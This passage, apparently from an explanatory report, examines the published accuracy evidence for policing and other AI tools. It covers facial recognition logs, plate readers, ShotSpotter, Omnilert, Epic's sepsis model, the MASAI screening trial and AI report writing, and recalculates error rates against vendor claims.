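Police forces classify their own alerts, sometimes without speaking to the person. The London log separates "confirmed" from "unconfirmed" alerts without defining either. An unconfirmed alert is presumably one where officers lost the person in the crowd or chose not to stop them, and so had to judge from the pictures. In 2026 the force listed about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed and none as false but unconfirmed. According to the log, then, whenever officers could not be sure, they decided that the camera was right. Even if all 50 were mistakes, only about 2.3% of alerts would have been false, which is still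 low but four times the rate based on confirmed errors alone.

Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) uses the same columns. For example, it lists 15 alerts in Manchester city centre on 12 December 2025, 13 as true and confirmed and two as true and unconfirmed. Essex Police, who use a different system, from Corsight, have no column for unconfirmed alerts and list every alert as either positive or incorrect. On one day they recorded 16 positive alerts but only nine interventions, so someone presumably judged the other seven matches correct by eye.

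The London log also contains clear errors. For Catford on 10 September 2026, it lists 13 alerts in total, but 13 true alerts and one false one. For Bromley on 29 September, it lists seven alerts and four arrests, but marks none of the alerts as true or false. For Uxbridge on 1 October, it gives a rate of 0.00008% for one false alert among 12,308 faces. The correct figure is 0.008%, so whoever filled in the row seems to have forgotten to multiply by 100.

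The same factor of 100 appears on Essex Police's website, where the force equates a risk of "less than 0.2%" with fewer than one false alert per 57,000 faces. One in 57,000 is about 0.002%. The page also reports four false positives in 76 deployments and "more than 108,000 faces", but that number of faces can't be right. The force's first 38 deployments alone involved 383,356 match attempts, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025). Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) quotes a total of 2.2 million faces for 2024 and 2025. The four errors would be one in 27,000 faces by the force's own count and one in 550,000 by Statewatch's figure. Here the slip makes the force look worse than it is, so it is probably carelessness. Anyone using these logs should recalculate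 the rates from the counts.

### The column for misses

According to the College of Policing, the cameras can miss somebody on the watchlist because of the surroundings, something about the person or a high threshold. None of the logs has a column for such misses, since the police don't know about them. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) describes a Home Office trial on passengers from ten sailings at the port of Holyhead, in which the cameras scanned 2,038 faces and raised no alerts. The log would look the same whether none of the 1,942 people on the watchlist was aboard or the cameras missed someone who was. Either could also explain the absence of correct alerts at London's stations.

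Counting misses requires knowing who walked past the cameras, so the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national institute for measurement, sends known people past them. In the summer of 2022 it mixed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras along with some police cadets, into the crowds at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff. Each wore a barcode badge, which staff scanned every time the volunteer walked past, usually ten times. The laboratory kept the video and a log of 3,988 walks by people whose identity it knew.

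The recordings can be used to test any system. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), staff ran Essex's algorithm on them twice. In the first run, they added the volunteers' photographs to a watchlist of about 180,000 real custody images and counted a miss for each walk on which the software failed to recognise the volunteer. In the second, they took the volunteers off the watchlist, so any match between a volunteer and someone on it was false.

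| Threshold | Walks on which the software recognised the volunteer | False alerts, list of 180,000 | Expected false positive rate, list of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | below 1 in 20,000 |

Essex uses a threshold of 55, which can't be compared with London's 0.64 because Corsight and NEC score faces on different scales. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes how Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, considered lowering the threshold to 51. This would find another 1.7% of the people on the list and raise false alarms by 0.23%, which he thought not necessarily worthwhile. The 0.23% must refer to the laboratory's list of 180,000, since it is far too high for a shorter one. Essex's own lists are about 80 times shorter, so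 for every 350,000 faces the lower threshold would mean about ten more false alerts and, at the rate Essex has been finding people, about three more people found. The choice then depends on how bad it is to stop ten innocent people, which a police force ought to judge.

The 89% is probably close to the best Essex could hope for. The volunteers had been told not to look down at their phones, the days were bright, and the watchlist photographs had been taken to custody standards on the same day. Wanted people are less likely to cooperate, and their custody photographs may be years old. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes a harder test by University of Cambridge researchers, in which 188 actors walked past Essex's own vans during live deployments in Chelmsford. At the same threshold of 55, the cameras identified about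 half of the actors on the watchlist.

Given the cameras' sensitivity, we can roughly estimate how many listed people they missed. Essex Police resumed using the cameras in April 2026 after a pause. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that the next 22 deployments scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, all correct. If the cameras catch 89% of listed people, they missed about 20 others. If they catch half, they missed about 170, roughly as many as they found.

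The same reasoning narrows down what happened on the railway. Even if the station cameras caught only half of the listed people who passed, the chance of missing ten out of ten would be about one in a thousand. So either very few people on the list came through, or a problem with the cameras, such as a bad angle, affected everybody. The force could have found out which by adding a few volunteers to the list and having them walk through the station.

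### Sixty false alerts that never came

The laboratory's test also seems to predict far more false alerts than Essex has had. It found a headline false positive rate of 0.017% for the Corsight algorithm, or one in 5,700. At that rate, the 353,000 faces scanned since April would produce about 60 false alerts, but Essex reported none.

Most of the gap comes from the length of the watchlist. Each extra photograph is another chance for a stranger to resemble someone on the list, so the laboratory assumes that false alerts rise in proportion to its length. The headline rate is for a list of 18,000. Essex Police's lists in the published log held between 1,872 and 2,645 people, which lowers the prediction to seven or eight false alerts.

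The estimate of seven or eight false alerts is unreliable, so a count of none is less surprising than it would otherwise be. The estimate is based on seven false alerts from three volunteers, and the laboratory's figures for each group imply that one woman set off five of them. She evidently looks a lot like someone in the custody images. Without her, the prediction for Essex would be about two false alerts, and a force that expects two will have none about one time in eight.

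There are other possible reasons. The laboratory's custody images were divided equally among Asian, Black and white people, and at this threshold no white volunteer set off a false alert. Essex is mostly white, so its crowds and watchlists may contain fewer of the lookalikes that the software mismatched in the test. The force also traced its four earlier false positives to poor-quality images, and the supplier has since recalibrated the system to reject such images.

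Essex Police may also have missed a false alert or two. Officers stepped in after only 143 of the 173 alerts, and one row of the log shows an "incorrect intervention" on a day with no incorrect alerts. That may be a typing error, which the force should be able to clarify. Nothing published shows how much each of these factors contributed, but together they can fairly easily account for the gap.

London has a similar discrepancy. The laboratory's tests suggested about one false alert in 6,000 faces for the Metropolitan Police at a threshold of 0.6, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. For the year to September 2025, the force reported one in 315,000, about one-fiftieth of that rate. A higher threshold, such as the 0.64 in the 2026 log, would explain some of the difference, but the published figures don't show how much.

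### Eight of the ten

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London in the year to September 2025 were Black. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The force said the breakdown was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Big Brother Watch called it "disturbing".

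A very lopsided result can be statistically significant even in a sample as small as ten. Whether this one is depends on the share of false alerts that would fall on Black people if the software treated everyone alike. If that share were one in seven, roughly the Black share of London's population, eight or more out of ten would come up by chance less than once in 100,000 times. If it were a third, this would happen about once in 300 times. The result would fall short of the usual 5% test only if the share were about half or more.

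The right share for comparison may well be higher than one in seven. The police send the cameras to crime hotspots, where the crowds differ from London's population as a whole, and a false alert requires a resemblance to somebody on the watchlist. If Black people are overrepresented on the list, Black passers-by will set off more false alerts even if the software tells everyone's faces apart equally well. That would explain the imbalance without reducing the harm to the people stopped.

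The software itself may also be worse at telling some faces apart. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Corsight algorithm, using the list of 180,000 and a threshold of 40, false alerts occurred on 10% of Black women's walks and 0.2% of white women's. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory found no significant difference between groups, but only three people were falsely flagged, so it was very unlikely to find one. London's algorithm is different, so these results show only that the problem can exist and that a high threshold can make false alerts too rare to measure it.

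To separate these explanations, a force would have to publish the ethnic make-up of its crowds and watchlists, along with several years of errors. Essex Police doesn't routinely collect data on the ethnic make-up of its watchlists. The force says this is because it chooses the people on them based solely on crime data and intelligence.

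## Audits that check the alerts afterwards

The officers who acted on the alerts supply the entries in facial recognition logs. In an audit, someone other than the vendor, such as an inspector general, a city comptroller or the police department's own analysts, later checks what every alert from a given period turned out to be. Including every alert prevents anyone from selecting only the good cases, and a thousand or so alerts are enough to estimate the false discovery rate to within about three percentage points.

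An audit's accuracy depends on the quality of its ground truth. Anyone can check the software's reading of a number plate against a saved photograph, but it is much harder to establish what caused a bang at two in the morning. Auditors also start from a list of alerts, so they learn almost nothing about the events the software missed, a limitation known as partial verification.

### Seven in ten alerts in Roseville

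Number-plate readers photograph passing cars. Software reads each plate and compares it with a *hotlist* of plates linked to stolen cars, felony warrants and other serious crimes. Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 for stolen or felony vehicles and found that 1,011 (71%) came from misread plates. The other 416 were correct matches. Business Insider obtained the records, according to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026).

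Flock Safety, which supplies Roseville's cameras, says they read more than 96% of plate characters correctly in optimal conditions. That figure and a 71% error rate can both be true.

A standard California plate has seven characters. If the software reads each one correctly 96% of the time, and its errors are independent, it reads the whole plate correctly about 75% of the time (0.96^7). The errors are probably not independent, since mud or glare can spoil several characters at once. Even so, 96% accuracy per character means that the software reads between 72% and 96% of plates fully correctly. The figure is 72% if every misread plate has one wrong character, and 96% if every misread plate has all seven wrong.

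Most misreadings do no harm, because the wrong string of characters is not on the hotlist either. But almost every passing car is innocent, so there are a great many misreadings, and a few will match a wanted plate by chance. Suppose that a million cars pass the cameras, that 100 of them are wanted, and that one misreading in 1,400 happens to match a plate on the hotlist. (These numbers are invented, and the last is chosen to give roughly Roseville's result.)

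| Characters read correctly | Plates fully right | Wanted cars flagged, out of 100 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 60% | 60 | 284 | 83% |
| 96% | 75% | 75 | 178 | 70% |
| 99% | 93% | 93 | 49 | 34% |

When the system reads 96% of characters correctly, 70% of alerts are false, even though only about one innocent car in 5,600 triggers one. The table also shows how much a few points of character accuracy matter. Flock has claimed between 93% and 99% accuracy at various times, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. If all those claims refer to characters, the share of alerts that are false ranges from five in six at 93% accuracy to one in three at 99%.

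The 71% is a share of alerts, though the headlines in Techdirt and Jalopnik treat it as the share of all plates that the cameras misread. The hotlist filters out nearly all the correct readings of innocent cars, so Roseville's cameras could read most plates correctly and still produce this figure. The police have not said how many cars passed the cameras, so nobody can work out the false positive rate.

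### Flock's reply and the cars that got away

Flock blamed the problem partly on what its spokeswoman called a "particularly unique deployment". Roseville had asked for cameras that capture only the backs of vehicles, to avoid photographing faces. Some of the hardware was old, and the cameras were higher and further from the traffic than Flock usually recommends. Flock also said performance had since improved significantly, which the police disputed.

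The first part of this reply is plausible and a good reason not to apply Roseville's 71% to other cities. It also means that Flock's 96% doesn't apply to Roseville, where conditions were evidently not optimal. Neither side has published newer figures that would confirm the improvement. Checking a couple of hundred recent alerts would be enough to test it, since a drop from 71% to, say, 40% would be obvious in a sample of that size.

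Fewer than 1,011 drivers were affected, because some of the false alerts were repeats for one resident's car. The software kept confusing an 8 with a 9 on the car's plate and reporting it as a wanted vehicle. Officers have learned to ignore alerts for that plate, and Jalopnik asks what will happen if somebody steals the car.

Misreadings also cause misses, because a wanted car with a misread plate doesn't match the hotlist. In the invented example, 25 of the 100 wanted cars drive past undetected. In at least two real cases in Roseville, the system failed to pick up vehicles that suspects were driving. A Flock product manager wrote to the department that "it pains me to no end that we are missing reads for you". He said he was building a tool to detect missed cars automatically, so that the company would not have to rely on customers to report them, as it presumably mostly did at the time.

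The police department stresses that the 71% applies only to automated alerts, not to manual searches, in which an officer looks up where a particular car has been. Searches are more common, but they use the same plate readings. If the software misread a suspect's plate, a detective who searches for the correct one will find nothing and may conclude that the car was never there.

The department says no misread plate in Roseville led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher first compares the photograph with the hotlist entry and asks the agency that listed the car whether it is still looking for the vehicle. An officer must then see the physical plate and read it back to the dispatcher before stopping anyone. At about ten false alerts a week, these checks take little work, so the city could reasonably keep a system whose alerts are usually wrong. Jalopnik lists six states that require police to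 verify an alert before a stop, and California isn't one of them.

### When the plate is right and the record is wrong

*Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, examines the police department's use of automated license plate readers in August and September 2025. The cameras read plates 210,568,103 times, and officers received alerts for 5,911 different plates. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but the car turned out not to be stolen.

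Unlike the Roseville error, which was a misreading by the software, these 161 cases came from incorrect data. Typically, a stolen car had been recovered but its plate was still on the hotlist. The Los Angeles police attributed such cases mostly to delays by other forces or by the cars' owners, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. Records can also be wrong from the start. Police in Minnesota stopped a motoring journalist, Joel Feder, because a department in California had entered the plate of the car he was reviewing as stolen.

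Misreadings and stale records need different checks. An officer who compares the plate with the hotlist will catch a misreading but not a stale record, because the plate is still on the list. To catch a stale record, someone has to call the agency that entered it, as Roseville's dispatchers do. Better cameras would not reduce alerts from stale records, and might increase them by correctly reading more plates with outdated entries.

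Expiry dates would help by removing stale records, but a short one also drops cars that are still missing. Setting a threshold involves the same trade-off between false positives and misses. Plates that the Los Angeles police enter by hand drop off their own list after three days, and Roseville's after 30, while entries in California's state database stay until the agency that made them removes them.

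The other outcomes in Los Angeles are harder to interpret.

| Recorded outcome | Number | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No action taken | 4,575 | Whether the car was really stolen |
| Stolen vehicle recovered | 337 | Whether police or the owner would have found it anyway |
| Plate right, car not stolen | 161 | Whether officers stopped the driver |
| Arrests | 74, from 68 stops | How many of the 337 recoveries these overlap with |

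The software also records "No action taken" when an officer enters nothing. Some of those officers may have been busy with another call, and some may have checked the car and found nothing wrong. The categories also overlap. The inspector general counted 1,182 alerts for which officers had entered an action that did not match what happened. Adding these to the 4,575 and the 161 gives 5,918, which is more than the number of plates.

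The share of alerts based on incorrect records is uncertain. The 161 cars found not to be stolen are 2.7% of the 5,911 plates, but that figure assumes that every car nobody followed up was really stolen. They are 32% of the 498 cases that ended with either a recovered car or a finding that it was not stolen, but those cases may not be typical. The inspector general recommends a standard way of recording stops that follow alerts, which would narrow the range between these two estimates.

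The inspector general also didn't publish the share of plates that were misread, although officers can mark an alert as incorrect, so Los Angeles can't be compared with Roseville. Dividing the 5,911 plates by the 210 million readings would also be a mistake. The readings come from all the city's cameras, but the alerts come only from cameras inside police cars, because the department keeps no record of what happened after alerts from its roof-mounted cameras.

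The 161 false alerts came from cameras made by Axon, one of the city's three vendors, which had read the plates correctly. Some news reports blamed the wrong company, including Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen*, which attributed the alerts to Flock, another of the vendors. 404 Media wrote that the police had pulled over 161 innocent people, but the inspector general counted alerts and did not establish how many led to a stop. A stale record can still be dangerous. Of the 68 stops that ended in arrests, officers carried out 46 as "high-risk" stops, in which they typically draw their guns and order everyone out of the car.

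### Gunshots that leave no evidence

ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses networks of microphones to detect gunfire. When a sensor picks up a likely shot, the system sends it to a review centre, where staff decide whether to alert the police. Auditors later check what officers found when they arrived.

Two city audits found no confirmation for most of ShotSpotter's gunshot alerts. In 2021, Chicago's inspector general reported that about 9% of police responses to the alerts had turned up evidence of a gun crime. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024) found that 13% of alerts matched confirmed shootings.

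The comptroller's audit did not confirm 87% of New York's alerts as shootings, but some of them may have been real, because an auditor can't tell a firework from a shot that left no trace. The comptroller's office counted a shooting as confirmed if the police had evidence such as shell casings, video, a witness, a victim or a 911 call, according to ASIS International. The police department objected that this leaves out real shots for which officers find no such evidence, and SoundThinking called the audit "gravely misinformed", according to FOX 5 NY's *Most alerts from the NYPD's gunfire detection system are unconfirmed shootings*.

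The police have a point. Officers may not find evidence of every real shooting, so the 13% is a minimum for the share of correct alerts. If officers find evidence of half of the real shootings they are sent to, 26% of the alerts were correct. For 90% to be correct, officers would have to find evidence of only about one real shooting in seven. That seems low for a search that includes casings, witnesses, video and 911 calls, but nobody in this dispute has measured the rate. The true share of correct alerts is probably well above 13% but far below 90%.

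The city's contract also uses a 90% figure, but as a requirement for sensitivity. ShotSpotter has to detect at least 90% of probable outdoor shootings with all but the smallest ammunition, and locate them to within 25 metres. A system could meet this requirement even if most of its alerts were fireworks, so the contract gave the vendor little reason to avoid false alerts. The auditors complained that the standard produced "artificially high ratings". The police replied, in the New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's Oversight of ShotSpotter Technology* (2024), that they were open to a better standard but that the auditors had not recommended one.

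More recent work has focused on what the alerts achieve. Pittsburgh's controller, Rachael Heisler, published *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* in August 2025. According to TribLive's coverage of the audit, fewer than 1% of the city's alerts had led to arrests, and gunshot injuries did not seem to have fallen since the system was introduced. The arrest rate is a poor measure of accuracy, because someone who fires a gun and runs has usually gone by the time the police arrive, so even a perfect detector could have a low arrest rate. The controller's office did credit ShotSpotter with faster responses, which might save a wounded person's life even when nobody is caught.

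Detroit's experience may have been worse. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (Blake, May 2026) tested the system against three benefits that SoundThinking advertises: responding to more gunfire, reaching the scene faster and finding more evidence. Blake concluded that it failed on all three. A one-page brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026), which cites a new causal study of the Detroit system, advises the city not to renew its contract. Blake and the Pittsburgh controller disagree about response times, but both could be right about their own city, because the gain depends on how quickly residents call 911 and how many officers are free.

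Chicago dropped ShotSpotter in 2024 but is now planning a new trial of gunshot detection, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. The city could use the trial to measure what the audits couldn't. Test shots at known times would show how many the sensors miss, and planted shell casings would show how often officers find evidence that is present.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

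On 20 October 2025, police with drawn guns confronted a student, Taki Allen, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been holding a bag of crisps. Omnilert, a system the county's schools use to search security camera footage for guns, had raised an alert.

Several people looked at the image before the police came. Omnilert's own monitoring team checked it, thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school system, a company spokesman told The Banner. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., according to the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it. But at 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon.

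Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Banner reported the findings in November 2025. The principal had opened the alert in a text message and enlarged the picture, and said they noticed the cancellation only later. The inspector general accepted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the second message. Fifteen people had received the notification. The school system said it had trained principals in person before switching Omnilert on, but it had no attendance records to prove it. The inspector general recommended regular training, a review of how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same form.

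The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand rather than to the crisp packet, whereas Omnilert had pointed to the lighting on the packet. He also found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't factor in race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather remains unconvinced. The inspector general's reasoning is weak, because software can make more mistakes with one group of people even if race isn't an input. Checking for bias would require comparing the false alerts for different groups of students, which isn't possible with a single incident.

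Omnilert had sent staff thousands of other alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. This strongly suggests that nearly all were false, but the share that didn't require a call isn't quite a false discovery rate. A toy gun could set off an understandable alert, and a police officer's gun could set off a correct one, without either needing a police response. Staff may also have called the police over some alerts that later proved false.

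In November 2026, Allen and three other current and former students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials. Their complaint describes the inspector general's finding as more than 99% false positives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). It also makes several claims that no court has tested:

- Officers ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.
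- The principal sent on a screenshot of the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, and never acknowledged the cancellation.
- Omnilert's software had flagged the bag as a gun with 90% confidence.

The students' lawyers also say that officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts, and that they had no adequate procedure for stopping a police response once an alert was cancelled (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026). Soon after the incident, Omnilert said the process had worked as intended. It has since apologised for the fear the students experienced and said it was reviewing the lawsuit.

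If the 90% figure is accurate, staff could easily misread it. The lawyers describe it as a 90% probability that there was a gun. A model's confidence score can be read that way only if someone has checked it against results and found that about nine in ten alerts with that score involve guns. That rate is very unlikely in a school system where fewer than one alert in a hundred needed the police. The district's own record of past alerts would have been a better guide for a principal than a "90%" on her phone.

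The same product has also failed to detect a real gun. In January 2025 a gunman opened fire at a school in Nashville, Tennessee, that used Omnilert, and the system raised no alert before the shooting began. Omnilert said that he was not close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading. That may well be correct, but it means that the system's sensitivity depends on where each school puts its cameras. A survivor sued the company in May 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*.

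## Tests and trials with a comparison

Even a careful audit can't show what would have happened without the tool. For example, some of the stolen cars that Los Angeles police recovered after plate-reader alerts might have turned up anyway, and an audit can't show how many. Finding out requires comparing cases where staff used the tool with similar cases where they didn't.

The fairest comparison is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool. If the Metropolitan Police had drawn lots among 20 busy high streets and put cameras on ten of them, London's general fall in crime and regression to the mean would have affected both groups alike. Any difference between the groups would have come from the cameras or from luck, and statisticians can estimate how much luck could explain.

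Many published tests are less ambitious. Some researchers run a tool at a new site and compare its output with an independent finding for every case, including those it didn't flag. They learn the tool's sensitivity and false discovery rate at that site, but not whether the alerts improved anything. Others run laboratory experiments, where they can change one condition at a time and know every right answer in advance.

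In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated artificial faces and blurred, darkened or turned them step by step. Real police photographs differ in too many ways at once to isolate the effects of such changes. The software they tested missed more people as images became blurrier or coarser. It made most of its false matches when images were close to full quality, probably because clear images also raise the similarity scores of strangers. But the software searched only 167 invented faces, so its error rates are a poor guide to those in a search through millions of real ones.

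### A sepsis alarm in new hospitals

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of those hospitals, offers a model that scores every patient for sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when researchers at the University of Michigan's health system published an independent test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

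Epic had reported an *area under the curve* of 76% to 83% for its sepsis model. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores would give 50%. The researchers measured 63% across 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients.

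Much of the gap came from the choice of ground truth. Malcom explains in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

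The team also compared the model with the doctors. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but 660 of them received antibiotics in good time. Only the other 183 could have benefited from an alert, or one in every 38 of all the patients flagged, with or without sepsis. A hospital could have collected hundreds of true success stories from the 660. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) later tested the same version in two Texas emergency departments and found worse results. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

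Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions at four health systems and set the thresholds so that each caught 60% of sepsis cases. With the new version, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% with the old one. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

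| Where | Version | Stays or visits | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 38,455 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 2 | 227,091 | 60% (set by researchers) | 13–26% |
| Tufts Medicine, 2024 | 2 | 31,951 | 62% | 14.5% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | 198,494 | 82% | 11% |

The 60% sensitivity is a little too high. The new version can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before they had one. At Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers sensitivity there to about 42%, although staff had presumably already noticed many of them. The definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so the figures leave out any patient whose sepsis both the model and the doctors overlooked.

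The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. Staff at all four systems also saw the new version's alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that then counted as confirmation. Two groups have avoided this problem by running a model silently, with its scores hidden from staff.

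*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports about six false alerts for each true one at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts when each hospital stay is counted once. But one patient can set off many alerts, and when the researchers checked every hour whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital that uses the score to put patients on a watchlist can plan around the first figure, but the second is closer to what nurses experience if every high score interrupts them.

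Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the same state. They found that 5,832 visits involved sepsis under the definition used to train the model, but only 2,366 did under the one American hospitals use for quality reporting. When the researchers kept only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common response to suspected sepsis, the area under the curve fell from 89% to 75%. The model's apparent ability to predict sepsis evidently depended in part on doctors already suspecting it.

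None of these tests measured whether alerts help patients, and trials of other sepsis alerts have had mixed results. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, describes a trial in which sites switched on a septic-shock alert in random order, and about 39% of patients received early treatment both with and without it. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reports a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in which a warning flag, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The message may have mattered as much as the prediction. How much an alert helps can depend on whether doctors already know about the problem and whether someone acts on the alert, as well as on the model's accuracy.

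### Breast screening in Sweden

Swedish radiologists ran one of the strongest trials of any AI tool in real use. The trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), randomly assigned 105,934 women screened between April 2021 and December 2022 to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and it highlighted suspicious areas for them.

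In the early results, reported by Hernström and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers with 61,248 readings, while those in the control group found 262 with 109,692. AI support led to 29% more cancers found with 44% less reading. An office that wanted a success story could have stopped at these figures, but they didn't show how many cancers each group had missed.

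To find cancers that screening had missed, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed women after screening and counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Their paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

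| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of the first two rows. Waiting for cancers to appear is an imperfect way to count misses, because some interval cancers grow after a scan that really was clear, and some slow cancers stay hidden for more than two years. But this method applies equally to both groups and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the software.

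The trial's main purpose was to rule out an increase of more than 20% in the rate of interval cancers with AI support. It narrowly succeeded, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Because that interval includes no change, the trial did not establish a reduction. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, nevertheless writes in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026) that its product "contributed to a 12% reduction" in interval cancers. That figure is the trial's best estimate, but chance could easily account for it.

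The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be luck, but it also needs careful interpretation. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomization should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, yet over the whole period doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Luck may explain some of the extra diagnoses, but most of the rest were probably cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected until the next screening or later. Finding them early may save lives, but a few might never have caused harm, and both kinds count as successes in the sensitivity figure. Longer follow-up would help distinguish them.

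The early success held up even on a cautious reading. With AI, radiologists did much less reading, called back almost exactly as many healthy women, and showed no sign of missing more cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging, though the researchers presented this comparison only as descriptive. Hospitals in the United States are unlikely to see the same reduction in reading, because it came from dropping most second readings, and one radiologist usually reads each mammogram there.

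### Hours saved

Claims about saved time are easier to test than claims about cancer, since a trial can finish in weeks. Axon, which makes body cameras for the police, says its Draft One software halves the time officers spend writing reports. The software drafts a report from a camera's audio, and the officer corrects and completes it.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried it for three months and decided not to keep it. Their deputy chief said they had hoped for significant time savings but "did not find that to be the case", according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). Officers had to check the drafts and add whatever they had seen but not said aloud. Techdirt gives no timings, so the deputy chief's verdict may be little more than an impression.

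*No Man's Hand* (2024), by Ian Adams and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of AI-assisted report writing with 85 officers in a medium-sized police department. AI assistance made no significant difference to the time spent on 755 reports, nor in a comparison covering about 6,000 reports over a year. The trial can't rule out a small saving, or a larger one with a later version of the software, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that writing time falls by half.

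People can badly misjudge whether a tool saves them time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, asked 16 experienced software developers to do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%.

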